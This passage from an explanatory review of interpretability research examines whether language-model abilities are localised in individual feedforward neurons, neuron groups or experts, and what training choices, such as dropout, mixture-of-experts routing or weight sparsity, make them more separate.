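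Many transcoder features correspond to single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and looked for features whose input and output weights both closely matched those of a single neuron (cosine similarity above 0.7). In late layers, these "neuron features" made up over half of all feature activations. They reappeared across training runs and accounted for most of the transcoder's faithfulness to the original model. The other features varied more between runs and had moved less from their random starting weights, so some of them may have learned little. Shabalin and Piotrowski still think the model also uses structure that doesn't line up with neurons, and that current methods capture it badly.

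### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

The strongest evidence for neurons comes from Arora and colleagues, who argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Studies that found features far superior to neurons had often treated the coordinates of a feedforward block's output, after the matrix $W_{out}$, as the neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before that matrix, which are feedforward neurons in the sense used here.

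The team tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of sentence. In the simplest, the verb directly follows the subject. The others put a phrase or a clause between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or put the verb inside the clause. For each kind of sentence, the team scored every unit on 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring units, mean-ablated the rest, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. They repeated this for circuits of many sizes and for several kinds of unit.

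With integrated gradients, circuits of feedforward activations were about 100 times smaller than equally effective circuits of block outputs, even though there are 3.5 times as many activations to choose from. This is probably because a neuron's output vector $u_k$ is usually nonzero in all 4,096 coordinates of the stream, so a circuit of block outputs may need thousands of units to capture the effect of one neuron.

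With integrated gradients, autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP. About 200 neurons, or 0.04% of the model's feedforward neurons, were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The number of distinct neurons is smaller, because they count a neuron once for each token position where it matters.

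The result doesn't depend on matched pairs. Neurons still gave the smallest circuits of any unit when scored on single sentences, with either mean or zero ablation. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of outputs and were close in size to circuits of features. Making the autoencoder four times wider made little difference.

The connections between neurons are much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. Only a few neurons may matter, but most of those seem to affect many others.

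### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement takes only one step, so Arora and colleagues also tested whether neurons separate the steps of a longer process. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. An earlier study of an Anthropic model had traced this process with features from cross-layer transcoders, which can write to several later layers at once.

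After excluding 12 neurons that turned up on every dataset, the team found 257 that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's top five answers to the Dallas question. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

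Scaling a single neuron in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the 50 examples. According to its description, the neuron responds to the word "is" when the text is about state capitals.

This is good evidence that a neuron can have a large and intelligible effect on one step of a process. It is weaker evidence that the whole process consists of tidy groups of neurons, because the team hand-picked 23 of 257 neurons based on their descriptions. Some of those descriptions fit loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds mainly to words ending in "un". Other neurons might also be able to switch the answer, as in Yavuz's experiments.

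Addition shows how finely a task can divide among neurons. For sums of two numbers up to 99, Arora and colleagues found neurons for each possible last digit of the answer. One neuron contributed more to sums ending in 2 than to other sums in 99.8% of comparisons. As a check, they looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers, such as 3 or 7, which should be of little use for decimal addition, and found almost none.

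These digit neurons may help explain why so few neurons recurred when Li and Subramani compared the circuits for different sums. A neuron that matters only for sums ending in 2 appears in the circuits for a tenth of the sums, so it can't appear in half of them, even if the model uses the same method for every sum.

In the other case, the model has to give the opposite of a word, such as "big" or "hot", in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons tracked the language, and tens tracked the word or the kind of property, such as size or temperature. But no single neuron was active for the relation "opposite of" on every prompt, so an operation can be essential to a task without a dedicated neuron.

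### A circuit for agreement is not a module for grammar

The experiment shows that 200 neurons are enough for the model to choose between two forms of a verb, given everything else it does with such a sentence. It does not show that these neurons are the model's grammar module. Only feedforward neurons were candidates for removal, so every attention head kept working, and mean ablation preserved whatever the sentences have in common. A circuit that had to produce a correct sentence from scratch would be far larger.

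The neurons seem to be more general than the task. The circuit includes a neuron at the subject that responds to plural nouns in several languages, and one at the last word before the verb that fires before forms of "be" in Italian, Dutch and English. Such neurons could be useful for translation, choosing pronouns or reading a contract. Arora and colleagues didn't ablate the circuit and test other abilities, so we don't know how specific it is to this task. They set out to show that neurons make small circuits, not that the circuits belong to one task.

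Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that agreement shares few units with other grammatical phenomena, so a complete list of "grammar neurons" would have to combine many such circuits. The Dallas circuit is narrower still, because its 257 neurons explain only one query. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes circuits for a single query from circuits for a capability, which have to reproduce performance on a whole dataset. To show that the Dallas neurons form a circuit for geography, someone would have to trace thousands of questions and find that the same neurons recurred.

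### Groups of neurons that are active together

If single neurons are too small to be capabilities and learned features depend on the dictionary, the natural unit may be a group of neurons. Researchers identified the groups discussed so far with a task in mind. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to find such groups without using labels.

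They ran 7,000 texts through three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The texts came in equal shares from seven categories, including coding, mathematics, translation and writing, but the algorithm never saw the categories. It received a table $A$ in which $A_{ij}$ is the average absolute activation of feedforward neuron $i$ on text $j$, rescaled so that each neuron is measured against its own usual level. The aim is to divide both the neurons and the texts into $K$ modules. Module $k$ consists of a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of texts $S_k$, and a good division maximises the product of two quantities:

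$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|} \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

The first, $\xi$, is the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own module. The second, $B$, stops the algorithm from creating one huge module and several tiny ones. $B$ is 100 when two modules each contain 100 neuron-text pairs, but only about 2 when one contains 199 and the other 1.

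Trying every division is impossible, so the algorithm improves one step by step:

1. Start from an ordinary clustering of neurons and texts.
2. Keep the texts where they are and move each neuron in turn to the module that makes $\xi B$ largest.
3. Keep the neurons where they are and do the same for each text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing moves.

With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, the new algorithm scored 25.2 million, compared with 16.9 million for the best of five standard clustering methods. This is unsurprising, since only the new algorithm was designed to maximise this score. A fairer test used the average activation of each module to predict which of the seven categories a new text belonged to. With 15 modules, a simple classifier was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the best standard method and 14% for guessing. The modules clearly carry information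 about the kind of text, though ordinary clusters carry nearly as much.

Yu and colleagues then had a language model describe the texts that activated each module most. Modules for programming, mathematics and writing appeared at every setting. With ten modules, one covered algorithmic programming, and with 20, separate modules covered debugging and systems programming. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the module for information retrieval was concentrated in the first two layers, while the one for programming peaked at layer 23.

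The modules are what the paper calls "decoupled" partly because its method assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so they can't overlap in any model. Yu and colleagues present this as a simplification that captures each neuron's main function, and suggest that later analysis could add its other functions. A neuron like the first one in the triangle would still be assigned to a single module.

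Some of the modules also don't correspond to capabilities. In one example with five modules, the descriptions were instructions to adopt a persona, short direct questions, text in languages other than English, creative writing and programming problems, and at least two of these are formats. Because the method uses only activity, it has the same weakness as the rankings that gave similar patterns of overlap in trained and random networks. Running it on an untrained model would show how much of the structure comes from the texts alone. The study also didn't ablate any of the modules, so it is unknown whether the programming module is necessary for programming.

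Grouping neurons by their effects might work better. Arora and colleagues say that their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret, and that the field needs principled ways to cluster them. One could compute attribution scores on many tasks and group the neurons that matter on the same examples, letting a neuron belong to several groups. Ablating each group and testing the model on every task would then show whether any group counts as a capability.

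## How does specialisation arise, and can training increase it?

Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token. This objective does not require the model to use separate neurons for code and grammar, so any specialisation must come from the data, the architecture or the way the weights change. Researchers have suggested several causes but have rarely tested one by changing it while keeping everything else the same.

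### Proposed causes

The brain may have specialised areas because activating fewer neurons uses less energy. Han and colleagues point out that this explanation doesn't apply to transformers, because their training objective doesn't penalise active neurons. They propose instead that transformers specialise because computations that share neurons can interfere with one another. This could happen when a text requires several computations at once. For example, predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel might take deduction, a judgement about motives and some physics about a bullet, and these could corrupt one another if they used the same neurons. Interference could also happen during learning, when an update that improves arithmetic changes neurons that grammar depends on.

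Han and colleagues didn't test either idea. Superposition is another way to limit interference, because tasks that rarely occur together can share neurons fairly safely. If interference during processing causes specialisation, the abilities most often used together should be the most separate. Language fits this prediction, since nearly every text requires it and it was the most separate of the four domains. But language tasks also differ from reasoning tasks in other ways, so this is weak support.

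Pochinkov and Schoots suggested that dropout may increase specialisation, but their comparison included only one model trained without it. Dropout could also reduce specialisation, because it makes every neuron unreliable during training and so favours spreading each skill over many neurons. Training the same model with and without dropout would help settle the question.

Architecture could affect specialisation because a mixture-of-experts model sends different tokens to different neurons, but the experts don't necessarily correspond to capabilities. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports a pre-registered ablation test on Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts, and concludes that the experts' apparent modularity "mostly dissolves".

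### Groups that settle before their neurons

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied how specialisation develops in T5, an ordinary transformer, and Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts in every second layer. They defined 576 narrow "sub-functions", each a yes-or-no classification. Of these, 529 classify which of two senses a word has, 39 classify whether a fact of a certain type is true, and 8 come from standard language tasks such as judging sentiment. A neuron scored highly on a sub-function if its peak activation on a text predicted the right label well. For each sub-function, they kept the highest-scoring 1% of neurons in each layer.

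Two sub-functions of the same kind shared more of their top neurons than two of different kinds. In networks with random weights, the overlap was about 1% everywhere, as expected by chance. This is more convincing evidence of specialisation than the overlap between activity rankings, which looked similar in trained and untrained models. Specialisation was far from complete, since fact and task sub-functions also shared more neurons than expected by chance.

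Zhang and colleagues then asked whether neurons with the same function belong to the same expert. T5 has no experts, so they divided its neurons into 16 groups per layer with MoEfication, the clustering method that Pochinkov and colleagues later used on Mistral. They called an expert functional if it contained significantly more top neurons for a function than chance would put there. The table shows the share of experts that passed this test:

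| | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch Transformer, its own experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

Many random groups pass the test for word senses because the test treats the 529 sub-functions as independent, even though they share many top neurons. Real experts therefore do only slightly better than random groups for word senses, but they do much better for tasks.

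To test whether T5 depends on these experts, Zhang and colleagues ranked them by how well their neurons predicted the labels in four datasets, then added noise to the top 10% in the last four layers. Accuracy fell by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. Adding noise to the same number of top neurons chosen individually did less damage, which they take as a sign that the neurons in an expert work together. But noise in the top experts also hurt performance on five datasets not used in the ranking, and they didn't check whether T5 could still tell word senses apart or recognise facts, so these experts might matter for every task.

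The effect was much smaller in Switch Transformer. Zhang and colleagues restricted its last four layers to either functional or non-functional experts, then fine-tuned the model on the tasks. The average score was 74.5 with only functional experts, 72.8 with only non-functional ones, and 73.2 with no restriction. Evidently, a model can perform well without its functional experts if it is fine-tuned after they are removed.

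Zhang and colleagues trained both models from scratch and, at each saved checkpoint, ranked the experts and the neurons by how well they predicted each sub-function. The expert rankings became stable (a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring checkpoints) after about 15% of training, while the neuron rankings took until about 75%. They conclude that a transformer first develops a coarse modular structure, and that the functions of individual neurons settle later.

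Part of this difference is expected, because an expert's score averages over many neurons and so fluctuates less. Averaging can't explain all of it, since the experts also settled sooner than random groups of neurons did. For T5, however, Zhang and colleagues chose the groups with hindsight, from the finished model. The rankings can also drift a long way over thousands of steps even when neighbouring checkpoints are very similar. And a stable grouping doesn't mean that every example uses the same components, since reuse of components across examples fell during OLMo-2-1B's pretraining.

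### Neurons for rare tokens

Some specialised neurons may not form such groups. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) found neurons with an exceptionally strong influence on how a model predicts tokens that are rare in its training text. These neurons were much like the others at the start of training and became specialised as it progressed.

Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, tested whether the neurons that most affect the prediction of rare tokens form clusters. Liu mean-ablated neurons in the last feedforward layer of GPT-2 XL and Pythia models, one at a time, and ranked them by how much the loss changed. For rare tokens, the top 15 to 20 neurons departed from the smooth decline that most of the others followed, and for common tokens none did. Liu then linked the rare-token neurons by how strongly their activations correlated, and calculated a modularity score,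 which is high when a network divides clearly into clusters. The scores were close to those of random neurons. In GPT-2 XL, neurons with positive and negative effects scored 0.11 and 0.07, compared with 0.09 for random neurons, and in Pythia-410M the corresponding scores were 0.05, 0.03 and 0.04. No attention head seemed to be dedicated to the rare-token neurons either, since ablating the most influential head reduced their activation by about 8% and ablating a random one reduced it by about 7%.

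In *Distributed Specialization* (2025), Liu, Wang and Li conclude that the specialisation is distributed rather than modular, but the result depends on how the links between neurons are measured. When they used mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, rare-token neurons scored higher for clustering than random ones in all five models tested (0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.15 to 0.19). The difference was statistically significant in only one model, and they still describe the neurons as unclustered. But if there were no real difference and the models were independent, the rare-token neurons would score higher in all five only about 3% of the time.

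A low score wouldn't rule out a module anyway, because the network contained only the rare-token neurons. The score shows whether those neurons split into smaller clusters, but not whether they form a single group separate from the rest of the layer. They might form such a group, since their activations vary together more than those of random neurons, and *Emergent Specialization* reports that they tend not to be active at the same time as other neurons. The rare-token studies therefore don't contradict the findings on T5 as directly as their titles suggest.

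### When a model knows the subject but has no neurons for it

*Decodable But Not Detachable* argues that the training data determine which domains get their own neurons. It compares two ways of dividing text into four domains, by academic subject (quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) and by language (English, Spanish, Chinese and Python code). The researchers tested both on the same three models, which have 1.5 to 7 billion parameters each and 939,008 feedforward neurons in total.

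For each neuron, they divided its average activation on one domain by the sum of its averages on all four, so a neuron with no preference scores 25% on each. They then zeroed the 2% of neurons with the strongest preference for a domain, measured the damage, and subtracted the damage from zeroing an equal number of random neurons. They left out the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall, because zeroing those harms performance on every domain.

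| | Academic subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 60% | None | 0.65% to 1.14% |
| Damage to the neurons' own domain | 12 to 18 points of accuracy | 1.82 to 3.37 nats |
| Damage to the other domains | 3 to 8 points of accuracy | −0.06 to 0.01 nats |

Nats measure how much worse the model predicts text. An increase in loss of 1.82 nats means that the probability of the right token typically falls to about a sixth. The most extreme case was Chinese in Mistral-7B, where zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese but only 0.013 nats on English. An increase of 8.58 nats makes the right token about 5,000 times less probable.

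A simple classifier could identify the academic subject from the models' activations with more than 85% accuracy, but this information was spread over neurons also used for the other subjects. *Decodable But Not Detachable* attributes this to token overlap in the training text. Chinese and English use almost entirely different tokens, so learning Chinese repeatedly changes one set of neurons and leaves most of the English ones alone. Biology and physics questions share most of their words and grammar, so learning either changes mostly the same neurons.

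This account is plausible, and it fits well with the finding that Hindi in Latin letters uses different neurons from Hindi in its usual script. But the study compares finished models and never varies the training data, so it can't establish the cause. Neurons that respond to Chinese characters would be more active on Chinese text regardless of what made them respond to those characters. A direct test would be to train one model on biology and law in ordinary English, and another on the same texts with the law written in an invented alphabet. If the account is right, only the second model should develop separate neurons for law.

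The only evidence about the role of training data is weak. Compared with zeroing random neurons, zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered accuracy on English maths problems by 10.0 points in Llama and 1.3 in Qwen, and raised it by 0.7 in Mistral. The paper attributes these differences to how much Chinese mathematics each model presumably saw in training. But Qwen, which comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, probably saw the most, and its 1.3-point drop amounts to only two problems out of 150.

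The contrast between subjects and languages may also be less sharp than it looks. The researchers measured subjects by accuracy on multiple-choice questions and languages by text prediction, which is more sensitive to the loss of neurons that help to produce particular tokens. Subjects also showed some specialisation, since removing a subject's own neurons harmed performance on that subject up to 2.4 times as much as on the others. Han and colleagues, who used attribution and much larger models, found a clear separation between physical and social reasoning, although both sets of tasks were in English. GPT-2 didn't show the same separation, which suggests that differences in vocabulary aren't enough to produce it. Differences between tokens may therefore be one cause of specialisation without being necessary for it.

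### Training an expert for each kind of thinking

If ordinary training separates abilities only partly, researchers can try to build the separation in. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, did this with five small models, the largest of which has 3 billion parameters. They made four copies of every block, including its attention heads, and assigned the copies to language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. A router sends each token to one copy in each layer. Training had three stages:

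1. They collected 3,055 worked answers to reasoning problems and had GPT-4o label each sentence with one of the four experts. Each expert then trained on the tokens with its label.
2. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary instruction examples, without any labels.

The division survived the third stage, even though the labelled examples made up only about 0.3% of the data. This is probably because the division reinforces itself. Once the router sends sums to the logic expert, that expert does most of the learning from sums and gets better at them. Ablating the logic expert caused a large drop on two maths benchmarks, while ablating the social expert slightly improved the scores. Ablating the language expert hurt performance on every benchmark. On a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, some tasks needed more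 than one expert.

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared their specialised models with a control that had the same four copies of each block and a similar amount of training data, but no stage that assigned the copies roles. The specialised models did as well as the control or better on maths, general knowledge and reasoning. The 1-billion-parameter Llama improved clearly, while the 3-billion-parameter one improved on only some benchmarks. The models need extra memory to store four copies of each block, although each token passes through only one. Training also separates only whole blocks, so algebra and formal logic could still share all their neurons inside the logic expert.

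### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) worked at the level of single neurons and used no labels. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

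They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform it with everything else mean-ablated. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well, and ablating them severely impaired performance on the task. In the simple circuit for closing a string, one feedforward neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

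That head uses only one value neuron. The neuron can have a definite meaning here because rotating the head's value coordinates would make most of the zeros nonzero and violate the constraint.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match leading models. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. On more complex tasks, the models still used neurons that also served other purposes. The main comparison measures the size of each circuit, but two small circuits could still overlap.

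### What imposed separation says about ordinary models

Training a model to keep abilities apart can show that separation is possible, but not that other models have it. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, the four-way division came from the labels, so finding a logic expert afterwards confirms that the training worked. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that the method can be applied to other divisions, such as technical fields or natural languages. The comparisons with ordinary models suggest, if anything, that abilities are less separate in those models, which needed circuits 16 times larger for the same tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) likewise found that a substantial share of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of Pythia-70M, an ordinary model.

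Sparse models can still suggest what to look for in ordinary ones. One sparse model closes nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. A long list should dilute this signal and make the model omit the second closing bracket. Long lists did cause this error, both in the sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. The ordinary models may therefore use the same method, though not necessarily in single neurons.

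Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the coordinate that tracks the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit for a second task had a weaker effect. The ordinary model evidently represents the type of quotation mark in some direction of its residual stream. However, the bridge can spread one sparse coordinate over all of the ordinary model's coordinates, so the experiment doesn't show that any of the ordinary model's neurons is dedicated to tracking the type of quotation mark.
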